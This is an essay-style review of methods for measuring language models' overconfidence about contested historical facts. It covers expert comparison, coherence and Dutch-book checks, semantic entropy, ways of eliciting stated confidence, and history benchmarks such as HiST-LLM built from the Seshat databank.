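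The other reply is to change the question and ask the model what share of specialists accept a claim, which a survey can approximate. People can estimate this fairly well. The experts in Buchner and colleagues' survey predicted quite closely how many of their peers would accept each paper's conclusions. If two models both give a disputed claim a 95% probability, they may still differ in their estimates of specialist opinion. A model that estimates 60% acceptance has registered the disagreement but discounted it, while one that estimates 95% is wrong about the field. Scoring only their confidence in the claim against the expert distribution would treat the two models alike.

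### Waiting for new evidence

New evidence sometimes settles a factual dispute about the past. Researchers long argued about whether Neanderthals and modern humans interbred. According to Observatory's *Why Did the Neanderthal Populations Disappear?*, ancient DNA established that they did, and that 1–4% of the genome of non-African people today comes from Neanderthals. If forecasters had given probabilities of interbreeding in the 1990s, we could now score those probabilities. We still couldn't score probabilities about why the Neanderthals disappeared, because that question remains open.

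To use this approach with a language model, a tester finds a dating study, excavation or DNA study whose results haven't been published, and writes down what result would count as yes. The model gives its probability, and the tester scores it when the results come out, much as for a forecasting question. Although the event is in the past, the model can't recall the answer unless a conference talk or early draft has leaked it. With enough questions, the tester can calculate the model's actual overconfidence about historical facts.

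The question has to match what the evidence can show. DNA from fourth-century graves north of the Danube could show where people's ancestors came from, but not whether they spoke Latin. Early results can also mislead. The first Neanderthal DNA, sequenced in 1997, came from mitochondria, which children inherit only from their mothers, and it showed no sign of interbreeding with modern humans. DNA from the cell nucleus later showed that the two groups had interbred.

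Archaeologists commonly combine radiocarbon dates with the order of soil layers. *A Projection-Based Approach to Bayesian Age Estimation under Stratigraphic Constraints* (2026) reports that some methods for doing this give biased estimates of how long a site was occupied, and that the bias gets worse as archaeologists date more samples.

Errors in laboratory results can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model assigns 80% to its answers and 80% of them are true, but the laboratory results are correct only 90% of the time. The results will agree with the model in $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of cases, so the model will appear 6 percentage points overconfident. The tester can allow for the error rate, if it is known, or ask the model what the laboratory will report, which turns the question into a forecast about a publication.

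The bigger limitation is that few disputes qualify. Archaeologists choose where to dig partly by where they expect to find something. The questions that resolve therefore aren't a random sample of contested history, and almost none will be about causes.

### Checking a model against itself

Coherence means that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability. A tester can check it today, without experts or new evidence. For example, suppose a model, asked separately about the low, intermediate and high readings of the Roman census of 28 BCE, gives them 80%, 30% and 25%. These add up to 135%. If exactly one reading is right, the model's average probability is 45% and the share of true statements is 33%. It has overstated these three claims by about 12 points on average, whichever one is true. (The tester would have to add "none of these" if a fourth reading is possible.)

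A model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers should total no more than 100%, so a higher total shows that the model is overconfident even when nobody knows the right answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions with only one right answer. When the model appeared to have given the answer itself, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure of confidence. When the answer appeared to come from the user, the totals were lower, at 135% to 243%. This check doesn't apply to a list of causes of the First World War, because more than one of them can be right.

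Incoherence can also be expressed as a guaranteed loss. If a model gives 30% to a Roman population of 70–80 million, 25% to more than 80 million, and only 45% to more than 70 million, someone could bet at those odds against the two narrower claims and on the broader one, and profit whatever the true figure was. Theorists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models this way on stock returns, asking about related events in separate sessions. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores.

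Coherent answers can still be badly overconfident. A model that gives the low count 100% and every alternative 0% leaves no room for a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar point out that such a dogmatic forecaster is perfectly coherent. They also found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

Disagreement among people may make some models less coherent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked two models for the probabilities of a statement and its negation, which should add up to 1. The sums from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, were off by 0.29 on average when the researchers read the probabilities from its first output token, and by 0.12 when it wrote them out. On 100 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, the first-token errors were larger where people disagreed more (a correlation of 0.45). Sums from Jev, a commercial model built to return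 probabilities, were off by only 0.06, and its errors showed no clear link with disagreement. The questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, so these results are at best weak evidence about history.

Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, put 14 statements to 13 models in four languages. The models gave the same yes-or-no answer in all four identical runs in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian and 81% in Russian. One of the sharpest splits between languages was over the statement that population, language and culture continued in Dacia after the Roman withdrawal, on which Russian answers often differed from the overall majority.

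Changing the answer with the language is hard to defend, but changing it between runs may be reasonable. The prompt forbade "it depends", and a model with no lean that picked a side at random would give four matching answers only one time in eight. Some of the instability could therefore be uncertainty that the format left no way to express. A better test would ask for probabilities in each language and compare them.

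We can also test a model's confidence by asking it for ranges. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models estimation questions with known answers and requested ranges that should contain the true value 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 65% of the time. When the true value is contested, we can't count how often the ranges contain it, but we can check whether they widen. A model's range for Italy's population under Augustus should be much wider, relative to its size, than its range for 1901, when Italy held a modern census. A range of 5.5–6.5 million for the Augustan period would amount to accepting the low count.

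*Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures both how wide a model's date ranges are and how often they contain the reference date, because a thousand-year range would rarely miss but would be of little use. It also checks whether the model's range covers the whole range in the museum catalogue. A tester could likewise check whether a model's range covers all the published estimates of a population, although it might be reasonable to exclude an estimate that most historians have abandoned.

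### When several answers are valid

Some researchers measure a model's uncertainty from its repeated answers rather than its stated confidence. They pose the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate semantic entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread across the groups. Researchers usually take low semantic entropy as a sign that the model's answer is reliable. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) shows that this sign is unreliable when a question has several valid answers.

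They write $p^*$ for the true distribution of valid answers and $p$ for the model's distribution, and split the model's total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\text{total} = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

$H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the valid answers, which measures how evenly they are spread. The other term measures how far the model is from that distribution, which is its real error. The Brier calculation above splits the same way, with 0.24 coming from the specialists' disagreement and 0.1225 from the model's distance from them.

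If a question has only one valid answer, the entropy of the true answer distribution, $H(p^*)$, is zero, and a model that spreads its answers widely must be making an error. But a wide spread may be correct if the question has several valid answers. A model that answers A half the time and B half the time makes no error if the valid answers are evenly split between them, but a large error if only A is valid. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's distribution can distinguish these cases.

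They then tested three small open models, each before and after instruction tuning. For questions with several valid answers, they used two datasets, MAQA (468 questions) and AmbigQA (2,553), and estimated the true distribution from how often each answer appeared with the question's subject in English Wikipedia. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the target was 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A measure's score is the chance that it correctly picks which of two questions the model has the larger error on. Guessing gives 0.5.

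| Measure | TriviaQA (one valid answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On the most ambiguous questions, some measures even gave results in the wrong direction. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones might score differently, but the proof doesn't depend on which model is used.

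The result applies most directly to questions about causes and interpretations, which can have several good answers, just as Elsa and Anna are both correct answers when someone asks for the name of a princess. Whether Latin speakers stayed in Dacia in large numbers has only one correct answer, but a similar confusion arises. A model whose answers split 60/40 might be accurately reflecting a divided literature, or it might have no information about the question.

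The Wikipedia counts are also a poor measure of how expert opinion is distributed. *Teaching the Causes of Great Depression to College Students* (2026) found that US history textbooks stress inequality, the stock market crash and underconsumption, while economic historians put more weight on falling demand, monetary policy and the financial system. A tester who scored models against counts of textbook pages would penalise them for agreeing with economic historians.

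### Choosing a method for each dispute

The choice depends mostly on whether the question has a definite answer and whether anyone is likely to find it.

| Kind of dispute | Suitable method | What a bad score means |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that a planned study could reveal, such as the date of a burial | Wait for the result, then calculate overconfidence and the Brier score | The model was wrong more often than it implied |
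| A fact with no new evidence in sight, such as the Roman Empire's population in 164 CE | Compare with specialists' own probabilities and ranges, and check coherence | The model is far from the specialists, or contradicts itself |
| A narrow counterfactual, such as whether war would have come in 1914 without the blank cheque | Compare with specialists' probabilities, and check the question against its negation | The same, with little hope of learning who was right |
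| An interpretation or moral judgment, such as whether Rome "fell" | Ask what share of specialists hold each view, and compare with a survey | The model has misread the field |
| An established event that some people deny | Score against the agreed answer | The model is wrong, or less sure than the evidence warrants |

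## Getting a model to state its confidence

Every scoring method above requires a figure for the model's confidence. A tester can ask the model for a number, read the probabilities the model computes for its next word, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These measures can give very different figures for the same model, so a fair comparison has to use the same one for both history questions and forecasts.

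### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. This works with any model, because the tester needs only the text of the reply. In 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could do this without special training. Miao Xiong and colleagues soon found that most of the probabilities models gave were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

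ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this method on 15 frontier models of the time, counting three reasoning settings of GPT-5 separately. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. There were 50 each of spatial puzzles, exact calculations, questions about a particular word in a well-known book, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The prompt asked for a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess. Each model took the test three times. Someone who guessed at random and always wrote 25 would expect a Brier score of 0.1875.

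| | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

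Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score as Claude Opus 4.6 because its higher accuracy made up for its worse calibration. The human tester was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the human score is a rough benchmark at best.

The kiosk question resembles poorly evidenced history, since the kiosk had a definite colour but the model had no way to find out what it was. On such questions, the better models mostly stated 25%. They were somewhat underconfident, because they were right more than a quarter of the time (perhaps some of the options were more plausible than others). So models can state low confidence when they plainly have no evidence. The Dacia question is a harder test, because a model's training data probably includes a lot about it, much of it written by people who were sure of the answer.

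### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For an open question, the tester can show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true". Both methods require access to the probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model has but many companies don't provide for their commercial models.

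In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the assistant versions of the six open-weight models had an average calibration error across all four options of 0.29 when confidence was measured by the probability they gave to "true", and 0.61 when it was measured by the percentage they stated. Both figures are high partly because three of every four options were wrong. Steyvers and Peters also report that token probabilities tend to track accuracy from one question to the next better than stated numbers do, although the training that turns a model into an assistant tends to inflate those probabilities.

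Token probabilities are hard to use for historical explanations, because a claim about why Rome left Dacia can be worded in many ways and no single token stands for it. They also become nearly useless if the model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning usually makes clear which answer is coming, so the next token is close to certain. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this effect in models that handle images as well as text.

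### Asking the same question many times

A tester can also sample ten answers to a question, as when measuring semantic entropy, and count how many agree. If eight do, the model's confidence is 80%. This method needs only the model's text output, but it takes ten times as much compute, and ten samples can measure confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. It can also conflict with the model's own ratings of those answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 trivia questions. For only 592 of them, the answer the model was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be correct.

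Measuring confidence by how often a model repeats an answer works badly for forecasts. A model that assigns an event a 70% chance may answer "yes" all ten times, because "yes" is the likelier answer, and the tester would record 100% confidence. Asking for a probability each time and averaging the results avoids this, but the tester is then relying on the model's stated numbers again.

Some published results make sampling look better than it is. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 being chance. Confidence based on ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 0.999. But that confidence was calculated by counting how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires an answer key that nobody has for a contested question.

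### An internal signal of accuracy

The same study suggests that models contain more information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence scored only 0.55 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.70 for its token probabilities and 0.81 for a simple statistical model that Cacioli fitted to its internal computations.

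In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied how such a signal relates to the number a model states, using three open-weight models with 7–8 billion parameters. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear direction is a set of weights for adding these numbers up into a single score.

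1. They asked the model each question 50 times, without mentioning confidence, to find out how often it got the answer right.
2. They recorded the activations just before the model began to answer, and fitted a set of weights that predicts this success rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score explained up to 55% of the variation on questions that they hadn't used for fitting.
3. They asked the model only how confident it was, without letting it answer, and fitted another set of weights that predicts the stated number. This score explained up to 85% of the variation.
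4. They compared the two sets of weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer.
5. They made a confidence direction from the difference between activations at high and low stated confidence, and added it to the activations while the model wrote its number. Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on trivia rose from 48% to 88%. When they subtracted the direction instead, it fell to 18%.

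The last step shows that the direction affects what the model states, rather than only correlating with it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions almost always have a similarity near zero, so this result isn't very remarkable. But it suggests that the model's stated confidence depends little on the information that best predicts its accuracy.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy score to decide how much to raise or lower the stated confidence on each question. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of this large improvement surely comes from fitting the score to questions with known answers. For contested history, a tester would have to fit the score to settled questions and hope it still worked on disputed ones. These models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones,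 whose activations outsiders can't see.

### Round numbers and ceilings

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. The models could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but each used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78–92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

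If a model states 95% about Dacia and 90% about an election, the difference may be little more than a habit of choosing certain round numbers, so a tester needs averages over many questions. All the models separated right from wrong answers somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20, but on a scale from 60 to 100 their ratings still clustered near the top. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three open-weight reasoning models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems, and that their confidence in wrong answers also clustered near the top.

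Asking for several estimates can reduce this crowding. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had models list five possible probabilities for a statement and a weight for each, then took the weighted average. Compared with asking for one number, this cut the share of answers at 0% or 100% by 6.5 to 39 percentage points in all 15 setups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In most setups, however, the estimates also changed less when the model received new information.

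Jhang also tested two ways of introducing that information. In 13 of the 15 setups, the probabilities moved 2 to 9 points less after "Someone said that" than after "Here is something else you learned". A history question that begins with "some historians argue" is therefore not comparable with a forecasting question that presents its background as fact.

### Before or after the answer

Models tend to be less confident if they give their confidence before answering. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed science questions in groups of ten to three models from 2024, asked how many the models could answer correctly, and collected the answers separately. This reduced average calibration error across nine sets of questions from 0.23 to 0.13 for GPT-4o and from 0.33 to 0.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with asking for an answer and a confidence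 together.

Some of this improvement could have come from grouping the questions in tens. But the models were more overconfident when they answered the ten questions and estimated their score in the same reply, so separating the two tasks seems to matter too. Asking for the estimate first lowers confidence, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. On college biology, where Claude 3 Sonnet was right almost 90% of the time, calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.17.

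Miao and Ungar found a possible reason in model activations. They calculated the difference between the average activations for high and low confidence, and between those for high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the two differences pointed in somewhat similar directions, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked for both a confidence and a solution, they pointed in opposing directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so asking for both at once may be enough to cause the effect.

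If the tester asks for the model's confidence after the answer has been given, the stated percentage can depend on who appears to have given that answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presenting an answer as the model's own rather than the user's raised the percentage by between 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. A tester can reduce overconfidence by presenting the answer as the user's, but has to do so for both history and forecasts to compare them fairly.

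### Listing the alternatives

Overconfidence falls most reliably when the model has to consider other answers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared prompts that asked for one answer with a confidence score, the two best guesses with a score for each, or every plausible answer with probabilities that add up to 100%. The table gives the calibration errors.

| What the model had to give | GPT-4.1, multiple choice | GPT-4.1, open questions | DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | DeepSeek-V3, open questions |
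|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a number | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Two guesses with a number each | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| All plausible answers, adding up to 100% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Much of the benefit came from requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. Without that requirement, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.14 to 0.22 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.10 to 0.18 on open ones. On open questions, the model could also put some probability on "None of the above", in case it had missed the right answer. Removing this option made GPT-4.1 slightly worse and a small Qwen model much worse.

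Rating the answers one at a time doesn't work as well, because seeing a claim can make a model more confident in it. To illustrate this, Wang and Stengel-Eskin imagine a model that knows nothing about a certain actor and gives 60% both to a birth year of 1980 and to one of 1990. They correct for the effect by dividing each number by the total. In the earlier example of the Roman census, where the three readings got 80%, 30% and 25%, the corrected probability of the low count is

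$$\frac{80}{80+30+25} \approx 59\%$$

The other readings get 22% and 19%. The full method also adjusts for answers that overlap and averages the result with the agreement between repeated samples. It used ten calls to the model and still beat plain sampling with 100 samples. The correction assumes that seeing a claim inflates the model's confidence in it by the same factor for every rival claim, which may not hold if one historical theory is much more famous than the others.

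### Reasoning at length

The evidence on long reasoning is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. One reasoning model cut its calibration error on trivia from 0.13 to 0.04 with almost no change in accuracy. Two of the six have identical figures throughout the main tables, which may be a copying error.

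In one example, a model's answer to a question about ancient Athens remained Cleisthenes, but its confidence rose when its reasoning mentioned that Cleisthenes had created the Council of 500 and fell when Pericles came up as an alternative. Removing this kind of exploring and backtracking from the reasoning made calibration worse.

But reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a small OpenAI model whose wrong answer went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without any new evidence.

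*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a test that is closer to contested history. Models had to guess the confidence level that scientists on the UN's climate panel had assigned to statements in the panel's reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as it was allowed more reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 49% of the levels correctly without a search engine and 89% with one. This improvement is weak evidence of better judgment, because the search could have found the original statement with its confidence level.

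The length of the reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain these results. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between length and confidence, and traced changes in confidence to expressions of certainty or doubt in the reasoning. On questions with several valid answers, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models stayed overconfident after short reasoning and became more cautious after longer reasoning. Reasoning probably helps when it raises plausible alternatives to the first answer and hurts when it only elaborates on that answer. A tester should therefore allow the model the same amount of reasoning on both kinds of question, and check whether it considers alternatives equally often on both.

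### One format for the past and the future

Of these methods, asking the model for a probability for each listed answer is the easiest to apply in the same way to disputed causes and forecasts. It works with commercial models and lets the model reason first. Sampling could create a false difference in confidence between the two kinds of question. If a question about causes has several good answers, the model's answers will vary and it will look unsure, while on a yes-or-no forecast it may pick the likelier answer every time and look certain.

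The listed answers must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so a plain list of causes won't work. For the New York election, the answers could be turnout above 1.3 million and turnout of 1.3 million or less. For whether war would have come in 1914 without the blank cheque, they could be yes, no, and "it could have gone either way". For a quantity such as Rome's population, they can be ranges. Jhang cites a 2010 experiment by Uriel Haran and colleagues in which people were less overconfident when they had to give a probability for every range.

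A full list also contains information that a single number leaves out. Suppose specialists split 45%, 35% and 20% over three explanations, A, B and C. One model gives them 60%, 35% and 5%, and another gives them 60%, 5% and 35%. Both choose A with 60% confidence, so a single number would make them look the same. Adding up the squared gaps from the specialists' shares separates them:

$$(0.60-0.45)^2+(0.35-0.35)^2+(0.05-0.20)^2 = 0.045$$

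$$(0.60-0.45)^2+(0.05-0.35)^2+(0.35-0.20)^2 = 0.135$$

The second model is three times as far from the specialists by this measure, because it gives almost no probability to their second most popular explanation. Labelling each probability with its answer also prevents the confusion in Nel's test, where a number apparently meant for "no" counted as the probability of "yes".

However, few people ask a chatbot for a list of probabilities. This format tends to lower confidence, so a test that uses it could find less overconfidence about history than people encounter when they ask an ordinary question and get a single answer.

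## Testing confidence on historical facts

Most tests of language models on history measure accuracy but not confidence. The tests that do record confidence mix history with science, art and television, and report a single combined result. No published test seems to show how overconfident current models are about historical facts in particular. The existing tests are still useful because accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be, and because one history database records whether the evidence for each fact is direct or indirect, and whether specialists dispute it.

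### How Seshat records the evidence

The Seshat Global History Databank has collected facts about past societies since 2011, mostly for the period between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution. Its researchers divide history into polities, which are politically independent units ranging from villages to empires. For each polity they look up whether it had certain features, such as writing, bridges or professional army officers, and they write a short justification for each answer. Seshat's *Code book* defines four main answers:

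- "Present" means that there is evidence the polity had the feature.
- "Absent" means that there is evidence the polity didn't have it.
- "Inferred present" means that other evidence implies the feature. If traders crossed large rivers overland and people built mostly in wood, they probably had bridges, even if no source mentions one.
- "Inferred absent" means that the sources would probably have mentioned the feature if it had existed. If many of a society's writings survive and nobody refers to a work of fiction, it probably had none.

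For example, the researchers coded shields as present in Bronze Age Latium, the region around Rome, because archaeologists had found them in men's graves. They coded battle axes as inferred present in Magadha, a state in northern India, between 450 and 605 CE. They relied on a description of infantry with battle axes in northern India in the seventh century, which was slightly too late to be direct evidence.

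The word "inferred" describes the kind of evidence, not how sure anyone should be. A historian could be 99% sure of the bridges but only 80% sure of a feature whose only evidence is one doubtful inscription.

### HiST-LLM

In 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned part of the databank into a test for language models, described in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. It has about 36,000 multiple-choice questions on more than 600 polities. In each question, the model has to choose which of the four codes applies to a feature of a polity in a given period. The researchers told seven models to act as history experts, gave them four worked examples, and had them summarise the evidence before choosing a letter. They required an answer even if the model was unsure, and didn't ask for a probability.

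Their main measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of right answers for each of the four codes. Because 47% of the right answers are "present", a model that always answered "present" would have an ordinary accuracy of 47% but a balanced accuracy of 25%, the same as guessing. In the two-choice version, which has only "present" and "absent", guessing gives 50%. The last column shows ordinary accuracy on the four-choice questions, from Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page.

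| Model | Balanced accuracy, four choices | Balanced accuracy, two choices | Ordinary accuracy, four choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 46.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 63.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.8% | 62.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.5% | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.0% | 60.2% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 57.6% | 38.9% |

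On ordinary accuracy, the two weakest models scored lower than a program that always answers "present". The two-choice scores are also low, so the models were often wrong about whether a feature existed, not just about how good the evidence for it was. All of these models are more than two years old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

GPT-4-Turbo did better on very early societies than on recent ones, with a balanced accuracy of 55.3% for 8000–6000 BCE and 38.7% for 1500–2000 CE. One likely reason is that many features were obviously missing from very early societies. For example, they had no writing, so they had no written fiction. A tester therefore can't assume that a model should be less confident about a fact just because it is older or because fewer sources survive.

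### Whether the models overstate the evidence

A model that answers "present" when the researchers coded "inferred present" is overstating the evidence, and one that makes the opposite mistake is understating it. Counting both mistakes would show which one a model makes more often. Hauser and colleagues report only how often each model gave each answer overall, without matching the answers to the codes. Stanford AIMS Lab's published results for individual questions show only whether each answer was right or wrong.

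In the overall totals, GPT-4o favoured the two "inferred" answers, for both presence and absence. If it had a general bias, it was probably towards treating direct evidence as indirect, so the totals don't suggest that every model overstates the evidence.

For the other models, we can get a rough idea by combining the two kinds of accuracy, assuming that both come from the same set of answers. Let $p$ be the share of "present" questions that a model got right and $r$ its average accuracy on the other three codes. Those three codes make up the remaining 53% of the questions in nearly equal parts. For Llama 3 70B, the balanced and ordinary accuracies give

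$$\frac{p + 3r}{4} = 0.395 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.47p + 0.53r \approx 0.527$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.85$ and $r \approx 0.24$, so the model got about 85% of the "present" questions right but only about 24% of the others. The same calculation for GPT-4-Turbo gives about 70% and 38%.

Llama 3 70B therefore seems to have answered "present" very readily. Some of these answers would have overstated the evidence for a feature that probably existed, and others would have reported a feature that didn't exist. We would need the answers themselves to count each kind.

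The prompt may also have blurred the distinction by listing the options in two different orders. Its general instructions list A to D as present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, but the questions list them as present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. A model that followed the general instructions and wrote C for "inferred present" would have been marked as answering "inferred absent". This probably didn't happen often, because the worked examples use the same order as the questions, but it affects the answers that the distinction depends on.

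Even a complete count of these mistakes wouldn't measure calibration. "Present" is a claim about the kind of evidence that survives, and a model could choose it while being only 55% sure it was right. To learn how confident the model was, a tester would have to ask it for a probability for each of the four answers.

### The disputed records that HiST-LLM leaves out

Seshat has other codes for cases where the four main ones don't fit. If experts disagree about whether a feature existed, the researchers record both answers in curly brackets. If it is unclear when a feature appeared, they use square brackets. An expert can code a feature as "unknown" when the surviving record is too incomplete to support even an inference. For quantities such as population, the researchers give a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, or list the rival figures if experts disagree.

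HiST-LLM uses only records with one of the four main codes, so it leaves out those marked as disputed or unknown in Seshat. This makes sense for a test of accuracy, which needs one right answer per question, but it removes most of the contested history that Seshat's compilers were unusually careful to record. Turchin et al. (2020), in *Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release*, call the unknown, uncertain and disputed data an important feature of the databank.

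Some disputes got into the test anyway. One worked example asks whether the ideology of Late Cappadocia, a kingdom in what is now Turkey, distinguished between men and women. The expected answer is "present", although the justification begins with a disagreement over how equal the sexes were in Zoroastrianism. Experts had reviewed only about 14,000 of the 36,000 answers, though Hauser and colleagues expect review to change fewer than 5% of them. The data release, *HiST-LLM* (2025), marks which answers experts reviewed and includes the written justifications, so a tester could look for similar cases.

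Seshat's live databank would be a better source for a test of confidence. It now stores each answer separately from a tag for its certainty, such as "confident" or "inferred", and its online records also show whether scholars dispute the answer. A tester could select some features with direct evidence, some that researchers inferred and some that scholars dispute, and ask a model for the probability that each one was present.

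On the first two groups, the tester could calculate overconfidence in the usual way. Suppose a model averages 90% confidence on features with direct evidence and is right 86% of the time, and averages 88% on inferred features and is right 65% of the time. It would be 4 points overconfident on the first group and 23 points overconfident on the second, because its confidence hardly fell when the evidence got worse. (Its accuracy on the second group would partly reflect mistakes by the people who made the inferences.)

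The disputed group has no agreed answers, but the tester could still check whether confidence falls there. If the model averages 89% on disputed features as well, it is probably not taking the disagreement into account. High confidence can be reasonable even for a feature coded "unknown". If 95% of comparable societies had roads, a model could reasonably give a 95% probability that a society with no evidence either way had them too. A fair comparison would therefore use the same kinds of feature in all the groups. Newer models may also have been trained on Seshat's pages, which would make them look better informed than they are.

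### Newer tests of history

Several later tests are harder or broader than HiST-LLM, but they too measure the quality of answers and not confidence.

HistBench has 414 questions in 29 ancient and modern languages. Some ask for a fact from a primary source, and others require the model to interpret a manuscript or an image. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, the paper that introduced it, reports accuracy of 18.6% for GPT-4o, 17.6% for Grok 3 and 15.0% for DeepSeek-R1. HistAgent, a system that combines GPT-4o with tools for translating, reading scanned text and searching archives, got 28.5% right on its first attempt and 36.5% when either of two attempts could count. Current models would probably do considerably better.

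*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on the history of the Chinese imperial examination, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions and 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. A model's score is the weighted share of criteria its answer meets, minus penalties for serious errors. On the questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, Qwen3-235B scored highest with 28.1 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning 14.1, and Llama 4 Scout 2.7.

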